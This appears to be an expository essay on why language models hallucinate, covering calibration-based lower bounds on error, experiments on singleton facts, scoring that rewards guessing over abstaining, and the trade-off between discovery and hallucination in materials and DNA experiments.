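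In this theorem, calibration applies to pieces of information, not individual words. Trigram models, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two, are calibrated word by word, yet they mostly produce gibberish. Kalai and Vempala use this to explain why modern models hallucinate more than trigram models did: a model can't write plausible falsehoods until it can write plausible statements.

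### Adding questions and "I don't know"

The original bound doesn't cover answering questions, which is how people usually use chatbots, or declining to answer. It is also very weak for birthdays. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the term with the factor of 300 is about 0.82, and the bound is uninformative unless the singleton rate exceeds that.

Kalai and colleagues deal with both problems in a newer theorem, which OpenAI first released in September 2025 and the journal *Nature* published in April 2026. The training data now consist of N examples, each a question with a response. Every question has one correct answer, picked at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The response in the training data is either that answer or "I don't know", and "I don't know" always counts as valid. A question is a singleton if exactly one example answers it. The singleton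 rate, sr, is the number of such questions divided by N. With probability at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. The 35 comes from requiring 99% certainty.

For birthdays, min|E| is 364, so 2/min|E| is about 0.005. The table gives the resulting limit for a calibrated model (δ = 0) when the singleton rate is 0.2.

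| Training examples, N | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 2.42 | none (the formula gives −2.2) |
| One million | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| One hundred million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| Ten billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

The limit rises above zero at about 330,000 examples. With fewer examples, a calibrated model might still make many errors, but the theorem does not prove that it must.

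The theorem comes with an example of a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate is close to this lower bound. The model memorises every answer in the training data. For a question with no answer there, it abstains with the same probability as the data source and otherwise picks an answer at random. With a hundred million examples, its error rate is at most about 0.20, so the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve on these birthdays is between 0.18 and 0.20.

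Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This summary is slightly loose because it leaves out the small terms and blurs the difference between facts and mentions of facts. For example, a million birthday statements might cover 300,000 people, 200,000 of whom appear once. The singleton rate would be 0.2, although two thirds of the birthdays would be singletons. The error rate also counts mentions, since questions that come up often have more weight.

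### Writing the truth and recognising it

The newer proof compares two tasks, writing valid statements and judging whether a given statement is valid. Kalai and colleagues show that writing is harder for a calibrated model, so one that fails at judging must also fail at writing.

They imagine a test in which half of the items are true statements from the source of the training data and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the result is:

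error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 arises because each error the model accepts adds at least twice as much to its error rate in writing as to its error rate in judging. The model gives such an error a probability above 1/|E| when writing, but the same error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test.

Suppose the model wrongly rejects a set of true statements that make up 10% of ordinary text, and therefore 5% of the test. If it is calibrated, about 10% of what it writes must also be statements with probabilities below the threshold. There are few true statements below the threshold and each has a tiny probability, so they can account for very little of that 10%, and the rest must be errors.

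A model can do no better than chance at judging an arbitrary fact that is missing from its training data. Suppose no training example gives a baker's birthday. Nothing in training depended on the correct date, so we can imagine picking it at random after training. Kalai and colleagues call this the key trick of the proof. If the model accepts 100 of the 365 dates, it rejects the right date with probability 265/365 and accepts a wrong one with probability 100/365. Right and wrong dates each make up half of the test, so its error rate is the average of the two, or one half. The error rate is the same if the model accepts 5 dates or 300. Doubling one half gives 1, so the entire missing mass turns into errors when the model writes.

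In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the inequality against models that never hallucinate. One always answers "I don't know". It doesn't contradict the inequality, because it is about as miscalibrated as a model can be. Another picks a true statement at random and is calibrated, but building it would require a list of every true statement, which the training data do not contain.

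A more realistic variant would pick only from the statements in its training data. It would never hallucinate, and its miscalibration would equal the missing mass. With a singleton rate of 0.2, δ would be about 0.2 and the limit would drop to zero. However, the model could never state a truth that was absent from its training data.

Training pushes models away from that solution. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 80% of the training text but 90% of what the model writes. Lowering their probabilities slightly, and raising the others to compensate, would make the training text more probable overall, which is the goal of training. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which this adjustment would improve the model's training score, so little miscalibration should remain once training has converged. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that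 a model trained only to predict text will also be calibrated about the meaning of its answers to familiar kinds of question, provided it can infer from the question alone how those answers will be distributed.

### Tests with films and biographies

The theorem is hard to test on a commercial model, because that would require counting every fact in its training data and measuring calibration over all possible statements. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built small data sets in which they could control both quantities. *PNAS* published the work in February 2026.

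Their first experiments used facts from the film database IMDb, each a list of six items: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They repeated facts a random number of times, using a heavy-tailed distribution that they could adjust to give almost any share of singletons. Then they drew 10,000 statements and trained a bigram model, which predicts each item only from the one before it. The model generated 10,000 new statements. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

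If those models had been calibrated, the theorem would have required nearly all of their statements to be false when every fact was a singleton. Only half were false, because miscalibration rose along with the singleton share. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably between kinds of model and data, so they use the theorem to predict the direction of the effect and do not strictly test the inequality. Kalai and colleagues say the results largely corroborate their theory. This is fair for the direction of the effect, but the check was not entirely independent. Miao and Kearns's paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, evidently Kalai and Vempala.

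For a more realistic test, Miao and Kearns wrote 10,000 artificial biographies with randomly chosen birth dates, home towns, employers and other details. They trained two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, all small by current standards, on samples in which the singleton share ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Samples with fewer singletons again led to fewer hallucinations.

Deliberately making a model miscalibrated reduced hallucination by about 40% in one run, where the singleton share was about 28%. The smallest T5 model was trained normally for two thirds of the time, and then 5% of the examples were repeated ten times each. Accuracy on direct questions, such as a named person's birthday, stayed roughly level, while a model without the repetition kept improving slightly.

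Miao and Kearns think the repetition works by making the model overconfident about the repeated facts, which leaves less probability for the uncertain statements, where rare truths and plausible falsehoods look alike. This is a much milder version of what happens in the model that only picks from statements it has read. The finding goes against the usual practice of removing duplicates from training data.

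The 40% figure is a best case, and it comes from T5, which is less like most current chatbots than GPT-2 is. T5 has a separate component that first reads the input, while GPT-2 and most current chatbots use a single component to predict text from left to right. In the GPT-2 models, repeating examples early in training reduced hallucination by 8 to 10%, but repeating them late increased it. Doing both gave no benefit in any of the models. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often, and that heavy repetition might impair its ability to learn general rules such as those of arithmetic.

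Miscalibration removes the theoretical minimum rate of hallucination, but it does not always make a model hallucinate less. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) studied a privacy method that adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. The noise spread the models' probabilities over more possible words, and hallucination increased.

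In one test, they trained a model on Wikipedia articles about AI that were newer than its original training data, then asked it to write those articles. When they trained it without the noise, the real articles supported 37.7% of its claims. With the stricter of two privacy settings, the figure was 31.6%, slightly less than the 32.9% for a model that was never trained on the articles. The private model wrote false facts in place of the rare ones it had failed to learn, rather than leaving them out.

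### What the theorem does not rule out

Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable, although their title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, is easy to read as a claim about all language models. OpenAI lists that idea among common misconceptions, arguing that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

The newer theorem gives a minimum error rate even though it allows a model to answer "I don't know", because a calibrated model gives that answer only about as often as it appears in the training data. People who don't know a baker's birthday rarely write that they don't know it. A model that abstained on every birthday it hadn't learned would therefore say "I don't know" more often than its training data does, and the theorem counts that difference as miscalibration.

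"Calibrated" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. A model that gives a date when it is sure and otherwise admits ignorance is calibrated in the everyday sense, since its confidence matches its accuracy, but miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, because it admits ignorance far more often than people do in ordinary text.

Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary calibration does not prevent hallucination either. A model that always answers wrongly, with 0% confidence each time, has no calibration error. OpenAI adds that a model need not be large to detect its own limits. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

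The theorem also describes a model at the end of pretraining, before developers teach it to behave as an assistant. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which show that the model was noticeably less calibrated after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. They see this as consistent with their theory, since the later stage also reduced hallucination, but they note that the exam measured a different kind of calibration from theirs. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* finds no theoretical reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, though it does not rule it out. The singleton rate therefore poorly predicts how often a finished chatbot hallucinates, which depends on how well the later training teaches it to abstain.

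Invented references are harder to reconcile with the theory. Even an uncited paper tends to appear several times in the training data, because its authors list it on web pages and CVs and indexes copy the details. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, yet made-up references are among the best-known hallucinations.

This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum for errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the additional errors to poor models, which represent some kind of information badly however much data they have. In their example, a trigram model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". It uses only the words "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" and must be wrong half of the time, although both phrases are common. Similarly, a neural network may store publication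 details less reliably than a plain database built from the same text. Kalai and Vempala conclude that letting a model consult such a database could help, even if the database contains nothing beyond the training data.

The explanation is plausible, but it also means that much of the problem lies outside the theorem. In Niimi's sample, GPT-4.1 often got details wrong even for papers with hundreds of citations, so for references at least, appearing more than once in training is far from enough for accurate recall. The singleton rate measures errors that even the most skilled model could avoid only by abstaining, and real models make many other errors.

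It is also unclear how far the minimum itself applies to real text. Kalai and Vempala concede that documents with several facts might make hallucination less likely, and that some people's lunches can be guessed from their habits. Kalai and colleagues expect other complications to raise the rate, including errors in the data and the many ways of wording a fact. Neither paper estimates the singleton rate of a real training set.

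### Why accuracy scores keep models guessing

Later training could in principle teach models to abstain whenever they are unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right, even a random date with a 1 in 365 chance, therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

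"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten tests from prominent language model rankings. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and under its scoring guide "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions, answering 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should always guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and scored 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini, which shows that o4-mini's lead had come entirely from guessing more often.

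As a remedy, they propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, a guess with probability q of being right scores q − L(1 − q) on average. Guessing then beats abstaining only when q is above L/(1 + L). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

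A February 2026 experiment tested how the choice of scoring affects a simple method of reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The table compares this consistency check with ordinary answering. The accuracy columns use plain SimpleQA questions. The penalised columns subtract one point for each wrong answer, and the scoring is explained in the question.

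| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with check | Penalised score, ordinary | Penalised score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers from every model, but it also reduced accuracy because some of the answers it withheld were correct. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. With the penalty, the check improved all four scores.

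Most of that reversal comes from the penalty itself, not from announcing it. When Kalai and colleagues applied the same penalty without mentioning it in the question, models still scored higher with the check. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Announcing the penalty mainly helped the models when they answered without the check, because they abstained more. But with announced penalties of 3 and 9, all four still had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by refusing every question.

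Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helps when the announced penalty is zero. Abstaining is pointless in that case, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. The small gains, of one or two percentage points, are evidence that a second attempt is useful and have little to do with abstention.

The experiment shows which habits the scores reward, but not how strongly the scores influence how developers train and select models. Developers do advertise accuracy on such tests, and they are unlikely to ignore it. Stated penalties also have a practical drawback, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Users rarely say how bad a wrong answer would be, so a model that abstains sensibly when the penalty is stated may still guess when someone simply asks for a birthday.

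## What the theorem implies for true statements that no one has written down

A model that abstained on everything missing from its training data would never invent a birthday, but it would never state anything new either. How much would be lost depends on how often the unseen statements a model produces are true. In Kalai and Vempala's theorem they are almost never true, but this comes from their definition of a fact and an assumption about unseen statements rather than from the proof, and neither the definition nor the assumption fits discovery well.

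### A fact is whatever the source can produce

Kalai and Vempala treat the source of the training documents as a fixed set of probabilities, one for each statement. A fact is any statement with a probability above zero, and everything else is a hallucination. In *Innovation* (May 2026), Nishant Das and Piyush Srivastava point out that the framework therefore has no semantic notion of truth. If the source is Wikipedia, they explain, a model hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. A correct remark about a street too minor for Wikipedia would therefore count as a hallucination.

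By the same definition, the missing mass depends on what people would write next. If a newspaper will print a baker's birthday next week, that birthday is part of the missing mass, although the baker's family has known it for decades. The boiling point of a compound that no chemist has made is not part of it, because no one can report it yet. If someone collected every statement that today's writers could make, the missing mass would be zero, but future scientific discoveries would still be unknown.

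Kalai and Vempala note that they could separate truth from what people write, which would require extra notation but wouldn't change their results. The boiling point would then be a fact, but it would still add nothing to the missing mass because it would never appear in text from the source.

The theorem also assumes that text comes from an unchanging source. This fits poorly with discoveries, which change what people write. No document described X-rays before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895, and many did soon afterwards. The theorem therefore covers unseen statements that people could already make, but not those that become possible only after an experiment.

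### The equal-likelihood assumption

Kalai and Vempala assume that, once the training data are fixed, every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact, and that falsehoods far outnumber facts. A small calculation shows that, under these assumptions, a model would almost never produce a true statement that is missing from its training data.

Suppose there are a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact. At most a million of the unseen statements can be facts, so each has at most a one in a million chance of being one. A model that produced only unseen statements would therefore be right at most once in a million attempts on average, whichever ones it produced.

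Uzunoglu and colleagues found this step in the original proof. If falsehoods outnumber facts by a factor of at least eᵐ, the expected probability that a model assigns to unseen truths is at most about e⁻ᵐ. For m = 10, the bound is about 0.00005. They conclude that, under these assumptions, no learning algorithm can make discoveries.

This is a fair reading of the mathematics, but Kalai and Vempala meant the assumption only for arbitrary facts, not for science. They ask how inventing a book title differs from writing the inequality 17 < 124398 if nobody has written either before. They answer that people know they can generate the inequality but not the book, and they think language models might be able to represent the same distinction.

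Even everyday facts do not always fit the assumption. If the training data include the fact that a woman ate at a certain deli last Tuesday, then the statement that she has eaten there at some time is certainly true, even though it may not appear in the data.

Kalai and Vempala also have a looser version of the theorem, in which some unseen statements can be likelier than others. An unseen statement may be up to r times as likely to be a fact as the average unseen statement, and the same factor limits how often people are expected to write it. This makes one of the small terms they subtract from the bound r times as large. With a million falsehoods for every fact and 99% certainty, that term is 0.0003 when r is 1 and 0.3 when r is 1,000. When r is about 3,300, the term reaches 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees anything, although unseen truths are still hard to guess, since even the likeliest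 unseen statement has only about a 0.3% chance of being true.

### Why giving up calibration does not help

The original theorem applies only to calibrated models. Das and Srivastava show that a badly calibrated model also cannot state new things without hallucinating, as long as the equal-likelihood assumption holds.

They say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability at all to statements outside its training data, and they call the total of that probability its innovation rate. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because all the training data are true. The converse is almost as simple. Take any unseen statement that an innovating model might produce. With K facts and |U| unseen statements, the chance that this one is a fact is at most K/|U|, so:

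probability that an innovating model hallucinates ≥ 1 − K/|U|

With a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, this probability is at least 99.9999%. The argument relies only on the scarcity of facts and the equal-likelihood assumption, not on calibration.

Taken alone, this is a weak result, because "hallucinates" here means only that some falsehood has a probability above zero. Nearly every language model meets that condition, since it gives every possible string at least a tiny probability. Das and Srivastava therefore also prove bounds on the rate. With probability at least 1 − d, for any d between K/|U| and 1:

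hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K / (d × |U|))

For 99% certainty in the same example, d is 0.01 and the factor in brackets is 0.9999. If 20% of a model's output is unseen, practically all of that 20% is false. Adding training data does not change this unless a smaller share of the model's output is then unseen.

Another bound in the paper holds with even greater certainty but guarantees much less, only a fraction 1/(K + 1) of the innovation rate. Its proof shows why no strategy works. If a model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of it lands on falsehoods because so few of them are true, and if it concentrates on a few, it has no basis for choosing the right ones.

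A model that correctly compares numbers nobody has compared before also innovates, but the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, while some unseen comparisons are certainly true and others certainly false. The link between innovation and hallucination therefore holds only where the training data gives no evidence about which unseen statements are true.

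Das and Srivastava tested the link on customer reviews, where the assumption probably fails. They trained simple models on 2,350 reviews to predict each word from the one to six words before it. Then they counted how many generated texts were absent from the training data and how many were not reviews at all, as judged by a person and four language models. The two rates were close for every model they trained. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so a fluent account of a meal that nobody ate would have passed. The test therefore measured whether texts made sense and had little to do with whether they were true.

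The paper's discussion is more useful for discovery. Das and Srivastava suggest there that innovation leads to hallucination when nothing checks a model's output against reality. If someone can evaluate its statements and adjust the model accordingly, hallucination may fall while innovation continues.

### Unseen truths that follow a pattern

A different line of theory assumes that truth has structure and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) builds on a result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which an algorithm is given a collection of possible "languages", each an infinite set of strings. An opponent secretly picks one language and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must produce a string that the opponent has not revealed, and it gets no feedback on whether that string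 belongs to the language.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm shown examples from an unknown language can learn to produce unseen members of it, provided the candidate languages can be numbered first, second, third and so on. After some finite time, the algorithm makes no more errors. For example, suppose each language consists of all multiples of some whole number, and an opponent reveals 12. That whole number could be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12, but 24 belongs to the language in every case, so the algorithm can state an unseen truth without knowing which language is the right one.

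Even with this guarantee, the algorithm gets no signal when its errors have stopped, and it may produce only a small part of the language. Panigrahi and colleagues also show that permanent error is unavoidable for some larger collections. For any error rate above zero, such as 30%, there is a collection on which an algorithm can achieve that long-run rate but no lower. In another collection, the opponent can stop any given algorithm from ever producing a correct unseen string.

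Most empirical science lies between the settings of these two theories. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, the training data contain no clues about unseen statements, while in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's, the clues are eventually good enough to eliminate error. In most empirical science, existing knowledge makes some guesses much better than others, but many are still wrong.

### Three bands of statements

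Uzunoglu and colleagues try to describe this middle ground. They keep most of Kalai and Vempala's framework but apply the equal-likelihood assumption to only some of the unseen statements. This gives three bands:

| Band | Contents | Chance of being true, given the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Statements in the training data | Certain |
| Frontier | Unseen statements that the training data make plausible | Between α and β |
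| Arbitrary | All other unseen statements | Close to zero, and equal for all |

Someone who has read about sodium chloride and potassium chloride can sensibly guess that rubidium chloride exists. If they have no further evidence, that statement belongs to the frontier. A claim about what a stranger had for lunch belongs to the arbitrary band. In this theory, a discovery is a true statement on the frontier that is not in the training data.

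The bands do not properly cover unseen statements that follow from the training data with certainty, such as a sum that nobody has written down. Uzunoglu and colleagues group these statements with the observed band, but their formal definition of that band includes only statements that occur in the data. The theory therefore does not really describe AI proofs of open problems, because a theorem follows from the axioms with certainty however hard its proof is to find.

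For the frontier itself, they derive an exchange rate between discoveries and falsehoods. Let γ be the expected share of a model's frontier output that is true, counting each statement by the probability the model gives it. Then:

expected discoveries / expected frontier falsehoods = γ / (1 − γ)

Every frontier statement has a chance of truth between α and β, so γ must lie between them too. If α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the model produces between one falsehood per discovery (γ = 0.5) and nine falsehoods per discovery (γ = 0.1). At γ = 0.25, it produces three.

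This is arithmetic more than a finding about language models. The ratio is favorable in a field where β is close to 1, because guesses there are nearly safe, and Uzunoglu and colleagues associate such a field with incremental science. Where α is close to 0, even a bold guess that is worth making will usually be wrong. The ratio also understates total errors because it leaves out falsehoods from the arbitrary band.

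### Upper and lower bounds on discovery

Uzunoglu and colleagues then connect discovery to singletons. For a calibrated model, more singletons mean more unseen output, and some of it may be true. With 99% certainty and N training documents, their upper bound is:

discovery rate ≤ β × (singleton rate + miscalibration + 4.1/√N)

The lower bound also needs ρ, which they call frontier leakage. This is the share of the model's unseen output that falls in the arbitrary band. The sparsity m now applies to that band alone:

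discovery rate ≥ α × (1 − ρ) × (singleton rate − miscalibration − 300e⁻ᵐ − 6.2/√N)

For a calibrated model with a million training documents, a singleton rate of 0.2 and leakage of 0.5, the upper bound is 0.5 × 0.204, or about 10% of the model's output, and the lower bound is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.194, or about 1%. These figures use α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, as before, and assume that facts are so rare in the arbitrary band that the term with m is negligible.

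Where a model falls between these limits depends on how well it chooses. The next table leaves out the small terms and counts everything in the arbitrary band as false. In each row, 20% of the output is unseen.

| Leakage, ρ | True share of frontier output, γ | Discoveries, share of all output | Falsehoods, share of all output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1% | 19% |
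| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 19.8% |

The last row is close to Kalai and Vempala's original setting, in which nearly every unseen statement is false. As leakage approaches 1, the lower bound on discovery falls to zero.

The singleton rate limits discovery only when a model is close to calibrated. Miscalibration raises the upper bound, so a model that produced only frontier statements could make discoveries in up to half of its output when β = 0.5, whatever its singleton rate. The proof also requires that no group of statements with similar probabilities contains both observed and frontier statements. A model fails this condition if it assigns a good guess about the same probability as a remembered fact.

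Uzunoglu and colleagues keep Kalai and Vempala's rule that a statement is true if the source could produce it. A "discovery" in their theorems is therefore a statement that is new to the model but that people could already write. The theorems set no limits on facts that are new to humans.

### Experiments on crystals and DNA

To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the singleton rate of training sets in two scientific fields and counted how often models recovered answers they had not seen. The two models tested are openly available: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose original training data end in June 2024, and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, whose data end in August 2024.

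The first field was materials science, with data from the Materials Project. *Accelerated data-driven materials science with the Materials Project* (2025) describes it as a platform for computed materials data, launched in 2011, with more than 600,000 users. A model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties such as stability, and the positions of the atoms in the crystal, but not which element was at each position. It had to name the exact chemical formula. The training examples came from the database as of November 2024, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 version.

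In the second field, gene regulation, a model received a 200-base stretch of DNA and a desired change in its activity in three types of human cell, and had to propose the one edit that produces this change. This data set appeared in October 2024, after both models' original training data end, so the researchers set aside random examples for testing instead of splitting the data by date.

For materials, a singleton was a chemical system (a set of elements) that occurred exactly once in the training set. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for instance, belong to the same system because both consist of hydrogen and oxygen. For DNA, a singleton was a sequence that shared no more than 150 bases with any other training example. Neither kind of singleton was a fact that appeared only once.

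The researchers built training sets with singleton rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In the first stage of training, the models learned to answer directly, from 10,000 materials or 20,000 DNA examples. In the second, they learned from 4,000 examples with reasoning that Claude Opus 5 wrote with access to the correct answers. Within each stage and field, all sets were the same size, and the models went through each set once.

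They scored the models in two ways. Pass@1 is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly in a single attempt, always taking its most probable next token. Pass@16 is the share for which at least one of 16 randomly varied attempts is correct. Both scores rose with the singleton rate, in both fields, for both models and after both stages. These are the pass@16 scores of gpt-oss-20b on materials after the second stage:

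| Information given to the model | Singleton rate 0 | Singleton rate 0.5 | Singleton rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Everything except atom positions | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

The gain from the lowest to the highest rate was 6.5 percentage points with the atom positions and 6.7 without, so these clues do not explain the trend. Most of the gain came in the upper half of the range. Allowing the model more reasoning raised its scores, but the trend remained.

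With no singletons and little miscalibration, the upper bound on discovery is close to zero, so it is surprising that the model found more than a fifth of the answers. Sixteen attempts make success easier, but the main reason is probably that the experiment counted singletons by chemical system rather than by formula. A training set in which every chemical system occurs at least twice can still contain thousands of formulas that each occur once. The experiment thus changed how the examples were spread over chemical systems, but may hardly have changed how often any single fact was repeated. The models had also read about chemistry in their original training, which the experiment did not change.

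### Whether more discoveries brought more falsehoods

The theory predicts that discoveries and hallucinations rise together. Uzunoglu and colleagues found this when they tested gpt-oss-20b on unused examples from the November 2024 database that supplied the training sets. As the singleton rate increased, the model produced more unseen formulas, both correct and incorrect.

The pattern was different on the later formulas. Between 98% and 99% of the model's output was unseen at every singleton rate, so that share could barely increase. Discoveries rose and hallucinations fell. The researchers attributed this to a change in the data. By a standard measure, the difference in element mix between the training sets and the later test set was nearly 13 times the difference between the training sets and the unused examples from November 2024. Their theorems apply only when training and test data come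 from the same source.

That explanation is reasonable, but it weakens the main materials result as support for the theory. If the theorems do not cover the later formulas, the rise in discoveries there cannot confirm the theorems. The DNA experiment and the unused materials examples are better tests because their training and test data share a source. The later formulas are closer to real scientific use. A higher singleton rate improved the exchange rate on these formulas, which the theory had not predicted.

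### Repetition and diversity

Repeated training removed the benefit of singletons. When gpt-oss-20b trained on the second-stage materials set three or five times, its discovery rate stayed roughly flat as the singleton rate rose. Extra passes helped when there were few singletons, but a single pass worked best when there were many. Calibration error was nearly constant across singleton rates after one pass, but rose with the singleton rate after repeated passes.

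Uzunoglu and colleagues predicted a weaker relationship from their lower bound, which subtracts miscalibration. Memorisation could explain the weaker relationship equally well, because after five passes the model has seen every "singleton" five times. In Miao and Kearns's experiments, repeating some examples reduced hallucination in certain models. The two studies suggest that repetition can suppress both true and false unseen statements, but no one has yet measured both effects in the same model.

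A training set with more singletons usually also covers more chemical systems, so diversity could explain the main result. To check, the researchers built sets of 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 systems and varied the singleton rate from 0 to 0.4. Discoveries still increased as the singleton rate rose.

This rules out the number of systems as the explanation, but the sets also differed in how the examples were spread across systems. At a singleton rate of 0, every system had two examples. At 0.4, 4,000 systems had one example each and the other 1,000 had six. The model may have gained from the systems with one example, from those with six, or from the combination. Sets that keep the singleton rate fixed but vary the number of examples for each of the other systems would help separate these possibilities.

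Singletons from one field did little for another, so they do not seem to give a model a general ability to make discoveries. A model trained only on DNA did much worse on materials, and its singleton rate made no difference there. With combined DNA and materials data, a higher singleton rate in the DNA data tended to help with materials, but the trend was uneven.

One plausible explanation is that training on isolated examples leads a model to use general patterns, because it can't rely on similar examples. That would help on this test, since 72.3% of the later materials belong to chemical systems absent from the training data.

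### Answers that people had already recorded

The researchers scored the models by exact match, so every correct answer in these experiments was already in a database. The test formulas were new to the training sets but not necessarily to humans, and some may not have been new to the database.

The Materials Project's public change log, *Database Versions*, lists what the project added between the two dates. Most of the new materials came from GNoME, a Google DeepMind project that used machine learning to predict stable crystals. The database gained 15,483 GNoME materials in December 2024 and roughly 30,000 more in April 2025. *Nature* published the GNoME work in 2023, before the cutoff of either model's original training data.

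In February 2025 the database also added 1,073 recalculated materials containing ytterbium. It had withdrawn all its ytterbium compounds in 2023 because of a fault in the calculations. The November 2024 version, which supplied the training data, likewise dropped 2,047 GNoME materials in preparation for a larger release. Any material that returned would look new in a comparison of the two versions. The log does not include the number of test formulas that were returning materials.

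Uzunoglu and colleagues offer some evidence against widespread memorisation of the answers. Before the experiment, both models were worse at predicting the files describing the test materials than those describing the training materials. But the test materials contain a different mix of elements, which could make their files harder to predict even if the models had already seen the formulas.

The prompts also included information that a real discoverer would lack. The atom positions came from the crystal that the model had to name, so somebody already knew or had calculated its structure. When the model had only the list of elements, its pass@16 score at a singleton rate of 1 fell from 27.8% to 13.9%. Recovering about one in seven formulas from so little information is still a real achievement, and far more than the equal-likelihood assumption would allow. It shows that a model can predict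 recorded results it has not seen, which is a reasonable approximation of discovery.

Exact matching can also be too strict. If a model proposes a different formula with all the requested properties, its answer counts as a hallucination. The experiments therefore probably overstate the number of falsehoods, by an unknown amount.

This is one reason α and β are so hard to estimate, as Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge. Without values for them, we can infer from the bounds that discoveries should rise with the singleton rate, but not by how much. Leakage is somewhat easier to estimate. The researchers treated a wrong formula as arbitrary if it appeared only once in 16 attempts, although a sensible guess might also appear only once. To measure what share of a model's unseen proposals are correct, someone would have to take a random sample and check each one by calculation or synthesis, including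 those that no database lists.

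## Facts that are rare in text but familiar to people

Many of the facts that models get wrong are even more familiar to people than the database entries in the crystal and DNA experiments. For example, a whole town may know which road floods every spring, although hardly anyone has written it down in text that would end up in a training set.

### What people leave out of text

People seldom write what they expect their readers to know already. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this reporting bias in a 2013 paper, *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. They counted words in large collections of text and found far more mentions of murder than of blinking or exhaling, even though everyone exhales thousands of times a day.

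How often something appears in text is therefore a poor guide to how often it happens and how many people know about it. Calibration in Kalai and Vempala's sense does not correct this, because it matches a model's output to what people write, with the same omissions.

Reporting bias matters less for systematic facts. Few texts state that a towel weighs more wet than dry, but a model can work it out. Every resident of a village knows its market day, but a model can't work that out from other facts because the choice of day is arbitrary.

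*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. About 6,100 questions came from official statistics, 4,000 from local Reddit forums and 4,700 from local news. The best model answered 56.8% of the narrative questions correctly, and none reached 15.5% on the numerical ones.

The numerical result has little to do with familiar knowledge, since few residents know their county's median household income either. The narrative questions are closer to what locals know, but some of the forum posts date from early 2025 and were probably too recent to be in the training data of several of the models.

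### Countries and languages

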